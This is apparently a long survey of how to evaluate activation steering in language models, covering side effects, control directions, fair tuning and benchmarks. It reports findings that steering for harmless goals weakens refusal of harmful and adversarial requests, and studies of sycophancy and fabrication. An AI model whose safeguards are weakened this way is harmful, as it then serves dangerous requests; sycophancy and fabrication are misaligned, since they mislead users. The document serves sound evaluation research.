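Both parts come from at most 2,039 unsteered answers per model, compared with about 128,000 steered answers for the full matrix.

For the tenth of side effects that the new method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% of the time on Gemma-3-4B, 78% on Gemma-3-12B and 71% on Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50–58% of the time. Raw cosine similarity was right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time for its own top tenth, and the differences between the two methods are too small to be significant.

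The forecasts have a clearer advantage in ranking behaviours from most increased to most decreased. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine similarity. The forecasts also work for behaviours without a usable steering vector. But these correlations cover only behaviours the probes could detect reliably, and they are far below the maximum of 0.79 to 0.91 possible given the measurement noise.

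The top tenth of predictions also contained only about a fifth of the largest measured effects. An operator could use the forecasts to decide what to test first, but a behaviour outside the top tenth may still change a lot.

### Where the links come from

Steering one behaviour can change another because the two occur together in the examples used to build the vector. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) examines vectors for warmth and sycophancy, and its training data contained few examples that were warm without being sycophantic. A vector computed as a difference of means from such data will include some of both traits. Making the two vectors perpendicular made the results easier to interpret but couldn't make up for the missing examples.

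Links between behaviours can also come from the model's training. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour never produced a second, at any layer or strength tested. After a round of fine-tuning, steering towards the first did produce the second. Fine-tuning may therefore make earlier measurements of side effects out of date.

Prompting has side effects of this kind too. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026), which Ong and colleagues cite, found that a model seems less expert when it is prompted to be concise. The paper tested 12 common style features, using prompts instead of steering, and found consistent links between them. An unsteered model prompted to be concise is therefore a useful comparison for one steered to be concise, because concise writing may seem somewhat less expert however the operator obtains it.

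### An average that hid the change

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how steering to reduce social bias affects pretrained and fine-tuned models. In the pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In the fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, a difference that was not visible in the aggregate score.

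The table shows how this could happen, using invented counts for 100 outputs and a score that ignores the unrelated ones.

| | Unsteered | Intended change | Unintended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 48 | 40 | 48 |
| Counter-stereotyped | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Unrelated | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Stereotyped share of the first two | 60% | 50% | 50% |

In the last column, the model produces as many stereotyped outputs as it did before the intervention. The score improves only because counter-stereotyped outputs have replaced unrelated ones, yet by that score both interventions appear to remove the bias completely. Reporting the counts of stereotyped, counter-stereotyped and unrelated outputs would make this visible. Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning makes hidden states point in more similar directions, which would link unrelated behaviours.

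### Side effects across safety tests

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) ran a wider comparison on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used five steering methods to reduce refusals, hallucination or bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. The datasets also covered reasoning, honesty, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

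They summarise the target effect as effectiveness, the share of the available headroom that steering gains. If a score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, effectiveness is 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%. For side effects they use entanglement:

entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²]

where the sum runs over the n datasets outside the target. If one score rises by 10 points, another falls by 10 and two don't change, the average change is zero but entanglement is 7.1 points. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, but it also means that the measure counts improvements as side effects of the same size as harms. Small random changes add to it as well. The individual scores are therefore still necessary to judge whether a side effect matters.

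Siu and colleagues found that every method substantially changed behaviours it was not meant to change. Social behaviours were the most affected, worsening by up to 76%, while reasoning scores were fairly stable. Steering to reduce refusals lowered scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%. Steering to reduce hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. However, on Llama and Qwen, one method for reducing refusals also made the models less likely to distort a user's opinion when rewording it.

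Two vectors with the same target can have opposite side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama away from inventing facts, a vector from the main axis of variation in the hidden states also made the model contradict its source text less often, while a difference-of-means vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model contradict it more often.

The standard setting excluded any combination of layer and strength whose average KL divergence on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1. Dropping this filter often more than doubled entanglement, but behaviour still changed a lot under settings that passed it. Another setting applied steering only to prompts that resembled those the intervention was meant for. This gave a better trade-off for refusal and hallucination but did poorly for bias, probably because the bias prompts were too similar to ordinary ones.

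### Three tests of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide the search for side effects into three tests:

- **General:** does the model keep its fluency and its scores on unrelated tasks?
- **Control:** does it keep behaviours closely related to the target?
- **Robustness:** does it keep those related behaviours on unusual or adversarial inputs?

The first experiment tested whether steering could stop models from refusing harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The control test checked whether the models still responded safely to harmful requests, and the robustness test used adversarial versions of such requests. The table gives results for difference-of-means vectors, which were built with extra examples meant to preserve appropriate refusals. Each cell shows the percentage before and after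 steering.

| Model | α | Answers harmless requests | MMLU | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on adversarial versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Safety on the adversarial versions fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of five methods and four models. Tests of general ability and ordinary refusals would have missed most of this decline.

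Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering largely preserved general ability, because few of the changes were statistically significant. The clearest exception was a gradient-trained vector on Qwen, which cut MMLU accuracy by 29 points. However, the lack of other significant changes is limited evidence that ability was preserved, because each test had 500 questions, too few to rule out a loss of several points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's seven-point fall on MMLU was not significant.

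In their second experiment, Goyal and Daumé steered models to follow a passage in the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned in training. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering with a difference-of-means vector at α = 4 raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 35% to 52%. Accuracy without a passage barely changed, from 49% to 48%. But when the passage was on a related topic and didn't answer the question, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. For example, the question might ask who won a basketball championship in 1994 while the passage named the 1996 winner.

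The vector probably made the model rely more on any passage, relevant or not. The control test couldn't detect this because its prompts contained no passages. A good control test should therefore use prompts that share the features of those steering is meant to affect, but that call for a different response.

### Weaker refusal after benign steering

Steering can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests even when the operator's aim is harmless. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports this for vectors meant to reduce needless refusals, improve formatting, or make a model more truthful or better at reasoning. On Gemma-7B-it, steering towards JSON output lowered the refusal rate on plainly harmful requests from 85% to 70%, and steering towards compliance with harmless requests lowered it to 53%. Refusal rates also fell on both Llama models tested, by 2 to 14 percentage points.

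Steering can also make models refuse more harmless requests, as Li, Fastowski and colleagues found in the experiments whose MMLU scores appeared earlier. A single overall refusal rate could hide both problems, because more refusals of harmless requests would offset fewer refusals of harmful ones.

Researchers disagree about whether an operator can predict the loss of safety from the steering vector alone. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted how much safety declined. Ong and colleagues found no such relationship. The correlation between this similarity and the measured change in refusal was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 on their three models, and none of the 95% intervals extended above +0.19. The results may not conflict directly, because Ong and colleagues tested borderline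 requests but not adversarial ones.

A vector's low cosine similarity with the refusal direction is not good evidence that the vector is safe. Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the refusal component from their vectors, which reduced the disturbance to safety but did not fully restore its original level. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* also concludes that isolating the harmful part of a vector takes more than one known direction, but finds that this part can be separated from the part that produces the target effect.

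### The choice of behaviours and judge

The share of behaviours that steering changes depends on which behaviours the researchers list. Many of Ong and colleagues' 67 behaviours involve adding something to an answer, such as examples, sources, caveats or next steps. A list with fewer of these behaviours and more safety behaviours would probably give less weight to the pattern of long and short answers. The 33–50% range also depends on sample size, because the experiment could detect only effects of about 0.1 points or more.

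The measured side effects also depend on the prompts, since a model can't show empathy while fixing a sorting function. Ong and colleagues used six kinds of prompt and averaged the results, so a behaviour that increased in coding and decreased in customer support could appear unchanged. They also calculated separate effects for each kind of prompt on Gemma-3-4B, but the differences between kinds were hard to reproduce, with a correlation of only 0.28 between two halves of the prompts.

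Most of these results also depend on judge models. A second judge, Qwen-3.6-27B, re-scored some of Ong and colleagues' answers, and its scores closely matched the first judge's, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But two judge models can share a bias. *What Can We Actually Steer?* warns that a judge may give exaggerated displays of a trait higher scores than subtle ones, which would make both target effects and side effects look larger.

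The human check gave much less reason to trust the judge's scores. A member of Ong and colleagues' team rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours without seeing those scores, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. The rank correlation with the judge reached the preset standard of 0.70 on only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and the use of analogies. The other 11 fell below the standard, the lowest at 0.30, so some of the measured side effects may be changes a human reader would not recognise.

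## Fair baselines and controls

What a measured effect means depends on which run serves as the baseline, and different baselines answer different questions.

| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Unsteered model, same prompts | How much does steering change in total? |
| Best ordinary prompt | Is steering needed? |
| Fine-tuning on the same data | Is it better to change the weights? |
| Random direction | Would any push of this size do the same? |
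| Direction from shuffled labels | Does the effect depend on which texts showed the behaviour? |
| Reversed direction | Does the effect reverse too? |

### The unsteered model

Comparing the steered run with an unsteered run shows the total change, whatever its cause. The two runs should differ only in the intervention, so they need the same prompts, chat template, token limit and decoding method. A simple check is to run the steering code with α = 0. If the answers differ from those of the model without the code, part of the apparent side effect comes from the software.

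The prompts should also be ones that people would use, unlike the vague prompt in the French translation experiment.

### Prompts and fine-tuning

Operators have little reason to steer a model if a prompt produces the same behaviour. The fair comparison is with the best prompt that a reasonable search can find, because a weak prompt makes steering look better than it is. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested a fixed template containing the target concept and a short instruction that a language model wrote for each concept. The table shows results on Gemma-2-2B-it, where a judge model scored answers from 0 to 2. HyperSteer uses a second network to generate the steering vectors.

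| | Rise in concept score | Fall in relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Instruction written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 |

HyperSteer performs about as well as the template but clearly worse than the tailored instruction. A study that compared it only with the template would have reached a different conclusion about whether steering was worthwhile.

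Fine-tuning is the natural comparison if changing the model's weights is an option. A common form that takes less computing power is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. The comparison is fair only if both methods learn from the same examples. Yang and colleagues gave every method 72 contrasting pairs per concept, but they ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts because they lacked computing power. The averages for full fine-tuning therefore cover a different set of concepts from the other averages. A stricter comparison would score every method on those 20.

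The number of examples can also affect how steering compares with LoRA. On Gemma-2-9B-it, difference-of-means steering with only a few examples kept a relatively large share of the effect it had with the full set, while LoRA needed more examples. A comparison that uses few examples could therefore favour steering more than one that uses the full set.

### The control from amnesic probing

Random-direction controls date back at least to *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether BERT, an early language model, uses grammatical information to predict words. The researchers trained classifiers to find that information in BERT's hidden states, removed the directions the classifiers relied on, and measured how much worse BERT then predicted words.

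Removing any directions from a hidden state can harm prediction, so the control, called Rand, removed the same number of directions as the main experiment but chose them at random. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy afterwards (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
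| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Ends of phrases | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing grammatical relations from BERT's hidden states does more harm than removing any other property tested. But removing 738 random directions does almost as much harm, because the hidden states have only 768 dimensions. The evidence is much stronger for parts of speech, where the gap between the two removals is 44 points. Elazar and colleagues concluded that a property matters only when removing it does more harm than removing the same number of random directions.

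They also checked whether they had removed too much by giving the property's labels back to the model and retraining its final step. This mostly restored performance, but accuracy for grammatical relations recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had probably erased other information too.

### Random, shuffled and reversed directions

In steering, the same control means adding a random vector. Luikham took scenarios where the unsteered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had made something up and subtracted one of two learned fabrication directions. The answers became honest in 96.6% of scenarios with one direction and 86.2% with the other, consistent with 28 and 25 scenarios out of 29. Random directions made the answers honest in 35% of scenarios on average. Every scenario started on the deceptive side of the cutoff, so any disturbance that moved an answer across it counted as a success. The learned directions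 still worked far better, but about a third of the apparent effect did not require a learned direction.

A label-shuffled direction is a closer match. Researchers make one by swapping the labels in about half of the contrasting pairs, chosen at random, and averaging as usual. This removes only the consistent link to the behaviour and keeps the texts, layer and calculation the same.

Raj ran both controls, and a third based on KL divergence, for 109 steering settings on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with 20 control directions of each kind per setting. Real vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the control averages were close to zero. The real vector had a larger effect than the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length random directions in 105 settings, the KL-matched directions in 92, and the shuffled directions in 79. Raj used these controls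 only for the target effect, so they don't show whether the damage to other abilities was specific to the vectors.

Reversing a vector separates changes that depend on its sign from changes that any push would cause. If Δ₊ is the change from adding the vector and Δ₋ the change from subtracting it, then

directional part = (Δ₊ − Δ₋) / 2

shared part = (Δ₊ + Δ₋) / 2

Raj's test of free writing shows why this is useful. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour. The table gives the average scores over the four models.

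| Behaviour | Δ₊ | Δ₋ | Directional part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.48 | −0.94 | +0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | −0.11 | −0.37 | +0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | +0.22 | +0.22 | 0 | +0.22 |

Adding and subtracting the hallucination vectors both increased hallucination, so in free writing the vectors acted like a general disturbance. Someone who tested only adding them would have called the result a success. The split is approximate because Raj chose the strengths for adding and subtracting separately.

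Reversing the steering direction can also show whether an improvement depends on that direction. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes raised scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the direction removed those gains or turned them into losses, so disturbing the model's representations was not enough to produce them.

Another control is to reverse the prompts. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026; not the team that studied query steering) steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite against sycophancy. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. When the user was wrong, steering made both models favour the correct answer more under both scoring methods. When the user was right, it made them favour the correct answer less in three of the four combinations of model and scoring method. In those three cases, the vector may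 simply have made the model more likely to disagree with the user.

### Why equal length is a weak match for damage

A random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction of interest. The cosine between them is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Qwen3-14B's hidden states have 5,120 dimensions, which gives a cosine of about 0.014, the same value Luo and colleagues measured.

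This matters because later layers respond very unevenly to different directions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive the cost of a small added vector δ as

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

where the matrix G describes how strongly the rest of the model passes on a push in each direction. The cost depends on where δ points as well as on its length.

Suppose a hidden state has 1,000 dimensions, and the model's sensitivity is 1,000 along one of them and 1 along each of the others. A random vector has, on average, a thousandth of its squared length in each dimension, so the model's average sensitivity to it is about 2. If a steering vector of the same length has 5% of its squared length in the sensitive dimension, the model's sensitivity to it is 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1, or about 51. The steering vector therefore changes the predictions about 25 times as much as the random vector does.

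The made-up figure of 5% is realistic. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the 15 directions along which small changes to a steering vector had the most erratic effects. On Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, these directions held 1–5% of the squared length of difference-of-means vectors, compared with about 0.4% for a random vector (15 out of roughly 4,000 dimensions). This part of the vector accounted for a disproportionate share of the change in the steered models' predictions, and removing it gave better free-text results in all 25 conditions tested. The sensitivity estimates came from only 12 prompts and one target word per task, so the exact directions are less certain than the overall finding that some directions are much more sensitive than others.

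A steering vector can do more damage than a random one for reasons unrelated to its concept, because it comes from real hidden states, which differ from each other mostly along directions that the model uses. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this by pushing hidden states at layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2 along the difference between two hidden states from unrelated texts, and along random directions of the same length. The real differences changed next-token predictions more. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports further evidence that GPT-2 is more sensitive to pushes towards real hidden states.

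The same explanation fits Luikham's finding that random directions raised perplexity much less than learned ones, though Pletenev found an exception. A better control for damage is a vector built the same way from a contrast unrelated to the target, such as texts about gardening versus texts about trains.

### Matching by length, covariance or KL divergence

Researchers have three main ways to make a random direction comparable with a steering vector.

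| Match by | What the two share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Size of the push | The model may barely respond to the random one |
| Covariance | Directions in which hidden states usually vary | One dimension can dominate |
| KL divergence | Average change in predictions on neutral prompts | Equalises part of the damage itself |

Researchers match covariance by drawing random vectors that vary in the same way as real hidden states. Lee and Heimersheim found that these vectors changed GPT-2's predictions about as much as differences between real hidden states did, which makes the vectors a better control than evenly spread random directions.

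The method fails in some newer models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that a single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly all the random directions then point along that dimension, so twenty of them on Qwen would amount to a single direction. The 95th percentile of the cosine between two random directions was 0.995 on Qwen and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.26 on OLMo-3-7B, which has no such dimension.

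Reblitz-Richardson recommends dividing each dimension by its standard deviation first. This suits measurements of angles, which that work studied. But a steering vector has to go back into the model in its original units, which would bring the dominant dimension back. The paper's alternative, removing every dimension with more than 5% of the variance, should be easier to use for steering.

Matching by KL divergence deals with sensitivity directly. For small pushes, the strength c that a direction v needs to reach a KL divergence of κ is

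c ≈ √(2κ / vᵀGv)

In the invented example, the random vector must be about five times as long as the steering vector, since √(51/2) is 5.05. Luo and colleagues tuned every direction to a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens on neutral prompts. On Qwen3-14B, evenly spread random directions then produced 26.5% as much of the target effect as the real vector. Raj's KL-matched controls averaged close to zero, perhaps because the average includes both strengthening and weakening a behaviour, which would cancel any general drift.

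The right way to match control directions to a steering vector depends on the question. KL-matched directions can show whether the steering vector has more of the target effect for the same disturbance, or whether it harms maths more than expected from that disturbance. They can't show whether it does more general damage than a random vector, because the matching has already made much of that damage equal. To test whether the vector is unusually damaging, it is better to match by length, preferably using vectors from unrelated contrasts.

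### When shuffled directions are too similar

Label shuffling can produce a control identical to the steering vector. Suppose all ten pairs in a tiny dataset give the same difference, d. If shuffling reverses three of them, the average is (7d − 3d)/10 = 0.4d. When researchers rescale this average to the original length, they get d, which is the steering vector itself. If shuffling reverses seven pairs, they get −d.

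Real pairs are less uniform, but shuffled directions can still overlap with the real vector. In the Qwen3-14B experiment, a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector. Four of the 320 had a larger target effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8. Luo and colleagues found similar overlap in 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all using Qwen models, and their analysis suggests that adding more pairs doesn't reduce it. This overlap may also explain why shuffled directions were the hardest of Raj's controls to beat.

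A vector that fails to beat shuffled directions may therefore still be specific to its concept. Reporting the cosines with the result lets readers see this, and computing them doesn't require running the model again.

The number of control directions limits how strong a conclusion can be. If k of B control directions do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), so with 20 directions it cannot fall below 0.048. Luo and colleagues planned to use 100 directions, but used 320 after realising that correcting for three kinds of control made their threshold of 0.01 impossible to reach with 100. Researchers who use fewer directions can still report how much the results vary between them. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five fixed random directions and reports that one average effect ranged from 4.84 to 5.06.

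### Fair tuning

A method that gets more attempts will usually look better. Suppose ten steering strengths all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each measurement has a standard error of one percentage point. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 71.5% on average. A single prompt with the same true accuracy, tested once, will average 70%. Each method should therefore get the same number of attempts, and researchers should choose each method's best version on one set of questions and report its score on another.

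Yang and colleagues used their full evaluation set to choose a strength for each method in their tests of other languages and smaller training sets. They acknowledge that this may have made the results somewhat optimistic.

In Raj's experiment, the rule was to choose the steering strength with the largest target effect among those that passed a limit on accuracy loss on three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag). The lower end of the 95% interval for each change in accuracy had to stay above −1, −3 or −5 points. On new questions, the target effect barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.124, but the accuracy limits held less well.

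| Loss limit | Settings with some steering | Passed again on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

To pass again, a setting needed a clear target effect and acceptable losses. Many failures at the 1-point limit may be noise from testing on too few questions. With 1,500 questions, if 5% of answers switch between right and wrong and the true loss is zero, the 95% margin is about 1.1 points, so even a harmless intervention would usually fail.

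A limit also protects only the abilities it covers. Under the 3-point limit, the chosen settings raised perplexity on WikiText-2 by 6.6% and lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 10.2 points on average. The GSM8K test had only 64 problems, so most of the individual drops were not statistically significant.

The most misleading form of tuning is to choose a different strength for each test. The table uses invented scores for one steering vector.

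| Strength | Truthfulness | Exam accuracy | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsteered) | 30 | 62 | 30 |
| 1 | 38 | 63 | 29 |
| 2 | 47 | 60 | 31 |
| 4 | 58 | 51 | 19 |
| Best of each column | 58 | 63 | 31 |

No single setting produces all the gains in the last row, where truthfulness rises by 28 points and the other two scores rise slightly. At strength 4, where truthfulness is 58, the model loses 11 points on both of the other tests.

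This happens in published work. For example, Sun and Moens tuned the strength separately for each task. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) keeps the best result for each baseline on each model and task, although its curves show that strengths that help on TruthfulQA can hurt on UltraFeedback, a test of general answer quality. It also tried only strengths that an earlier paper had used for a different method, ODESteer. Difference-of-means steering often kept improving on UltraFeedback as strength rose, so its best setting may lie outside the range tested.

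### Comparing at equal target effect

Two steering methods, each at its best strength, usually differ in both target effect and side effects, which makes it hard to say which is better. If their strengths are instead set so that both produce the same target effect, only the side effects are left to compare.

*FishBack* does this for verb forms, such as steering a model from "run" to "runs". Wang and colleagues adjust each method's strength by bisection until the new verb form reaches a set probability. They then measure KL divergence over all the other words, so the intended change doesn't count as damage. Difference-of-means steering had a median of 2.2 times the KL divergence of their own method on Llama-3-8B, and 1.4 times on GPT-2 Small.

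The number of cases in the Llama-3-8B comparisons ranges from 84 to 236, probably because some methods couldn't reach the target in every case. If so, a method that fails on the hard cases has its damage measured only on the easy ones. Researchers should report both the damage and the share of cases in which each method reached the target.

Bisection is slow when each measurement requires grading hundreds of answers. A rougher approach is to interpolate between a few strengths. Suppose method A lowers accuracy by 3 points at a target effect of 20 and by 9 points at an effect of 40, while method B lowers it by 5 points at an effect of 30. Linear interpolation gives a 6-point drop for A at an effect of 30. But accuracy tends to fall faster as strength increases, so A's true drop is probably a little smaller, and the methods are about equal.

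### What researchers recommended in 2024

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argued that a sound evaluation should test open-ended answers, consider token probabilities, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include a meaningful baseline.

Two examples on Llama 2 7B Chat motivated the first two points. In the first, the model was steered to accept correction, and it agreed to a change in its tone when given the options "yes" and "no". When the options were removed, it said it could not change its tone without authorisation. In the second, the model was steered towards short-term rewards and offered a car now or a better one in a year. It chose to wait, which looked like a failure of steering, but "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 as the next word, so another random draw could have given the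 opposite answer.

Their own test compared the probabilities of two prepared continuations, one showing the behaviour and one not. Steering towards short-term rewards made both kinds less likely, but simply comparing the two could make this look like a success. GPT-4 wrote the continuations, so the test only approximates what Llama would write. The test also measured only the target effect.

Other steering researchers gave more practical advice in the same year. They recommended using shared benchmarks and realistic tasks, deliberately searching for failures, and reporting lost performance, as measured by small versions of standard benchmarks and perplexity on high-quality text.

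Three studies from 2026 follow much of this advice, each with gaps.

| | Free writing | Probabilities of target answers | Ordinary prompt as baseline | Random or shuffled directions | Strength chosen on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Raj | Three behaviours | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | 64 facts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

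Braun and colleagues and Sprejer and colleagues also included prompted models as baselines.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a team wants to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less sycophantic with a difference-of-means vector. All the results below are invented.

The team first splits its data into 900 contrasting pairs to build the vector, 300 questions to choose the settings and another 300 for the final test, the same split that Raj used for sycophancy. Each side-effect test also has separate questions for choosing the settings and for the final test.

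Before steering anything, the team writes down one measure for each kind of task and the largest loss it will accept.

| Kind of task | Measure | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles | 5% rise |
| Multiple choice | MMLU accuracy, 1,500 questions | 3 points |
| Worked answers | GSM8K accuracy, 1,319 problems | 5 points |
| Free writing | Coherence out of 100 from a judge model, with people rating a sample | 3 points |
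| Translation | COMET out of 100, plus the share in the right language | 2 points |
| Related behaviour | Agreement with users who are right | 5 points |

The limits apply to the worse end of the 95% interval. GSM8K has a looser limit because worked answers switch between right and wrong more often. If steering switches 15% of them, the margin of error alone is about 2 points.

The team tries four relative steering strengths at each of three layers, which makes 12 settings. To keep the search fair, it also tries 12 prompts and 12 LoRA settings on the same selection data. Steering gives these results on the selection data at the best layer, and the other four measures stay within their limits.

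| Relative strength | Fall in sycophancy (points) | MMLU, lower end | GSM8K, lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | −0.8 | −1.9 |
| 0.10 | 14 | −1.5 | −3.6 |
| 0.15 | 21 | −2.6 | −6.8 |
| 0.20 | 25 | −5.1 | −13.0 |

The team chooses a steering strength of 0.10, although MMLU alone would have allowed 0.15. It uses this strength for every later test, including the one for sycophancy. If the best prompt lowers sycophancy by only 10 points, the team also compares the prompt's side effects with those of steering at about 0.075, which should lower sycophancy by the same amount.

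The team then runs the controls at the chosen setting. It reverses the vector and compares the target effect with that of 100 random directions that have the same KL divergence on neutral prompts. It compares the damage with that of 20 vectors of equal length from unrelated contrasts. If these 20 vectors lower GSM8K scores as much as the sycophancy vector does, the loss has little to do with sycophancy, and steering at a different layer or over a shorter span might avoid it.

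The team also repeats the steps that involve chance. It samples three answers to each writing prompt, runs the unsteered model twice, and rebuilds the vector from five different samples of the pairs.

The team then opens the final test data for the first time. Suppose the lower end for GSM8K is now −5.4 points. The intervention has failed to stay within its limit, and the team reports that. If the team fell back to 0.05 and tested again on the same problems, it would be using the test data for selection, so a second attempt needs new problems.

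## Benchmarks that compare many methods at many strengths

The protocol above suits a team testing one vector for one purpose. To compare steering methods in general, researchers have to run all of them on the same models and targets, each at a range of strengths. In the two largest benchmarks described here, prompting is hard to beat, and whether the best steering methods beat it depends on which side effects are counted.

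### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to include a given concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. They tested two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others.

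A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept, how closely it related to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33.

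This stops a strong target effect from making up for nonsense. But an answer that steering left unchanged usually gets 0 for the concept, and an answer that steering turned into gibberish gets 0 for fluency, so both score 0 overall. A low average therefore doesn't show whether a method is too weak or too destructive.

| | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
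| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that steering was still far behind prompting and fine-tuning. On Gemma-2-2B, that conclusion depends on whether LoReFT counts as steering. LoReFT, which trains small edits to the hidden states and leaves the weights unchanged, roughly tied with prompting on that model. Wu and colleagues class it as fine-tuning, but Yang and colleagues class it as steering. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting was clearly ahead of every other method.

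Sparse autoencoders scored low partly because the wrong features were chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to concepts using tags people had put on forum posts, and tuned the strength separately for each feature. Their scores came close to AxBench's LoRA score but stayed below prompting. They also argue that the prompting baseline can seem unfair because the models were trained to follow instructions. That training explains why prompting does well, but it gives an operator choosing a method no reason to discount prompting's scores.

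AxBench measures only two kinds of side effect, lost relevance and lost fluency. It does not test knowledge, maths, bias, refusals or resistance to harmful requests. The relevance judge considers only the topic, so a false answer on the right subject can get full marks. Answers stop after 128 tokens, so the benchmark misses any later collapse. The judge is also only moderately reliable. When five people rated 30 answers each, the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between pairs of people.

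### Steering that imitates a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tried to close the gap by copying what a prompt does inside the model. They ran models with and without a steering prompt and recorded the difference in the hidden states. The prompt changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token. Their method learns a direction v and a gate that sets how hard to push each token:

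h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

Training sets w, b and v. The version called A-PSR does this at every layer, and S-PSR does it at one.

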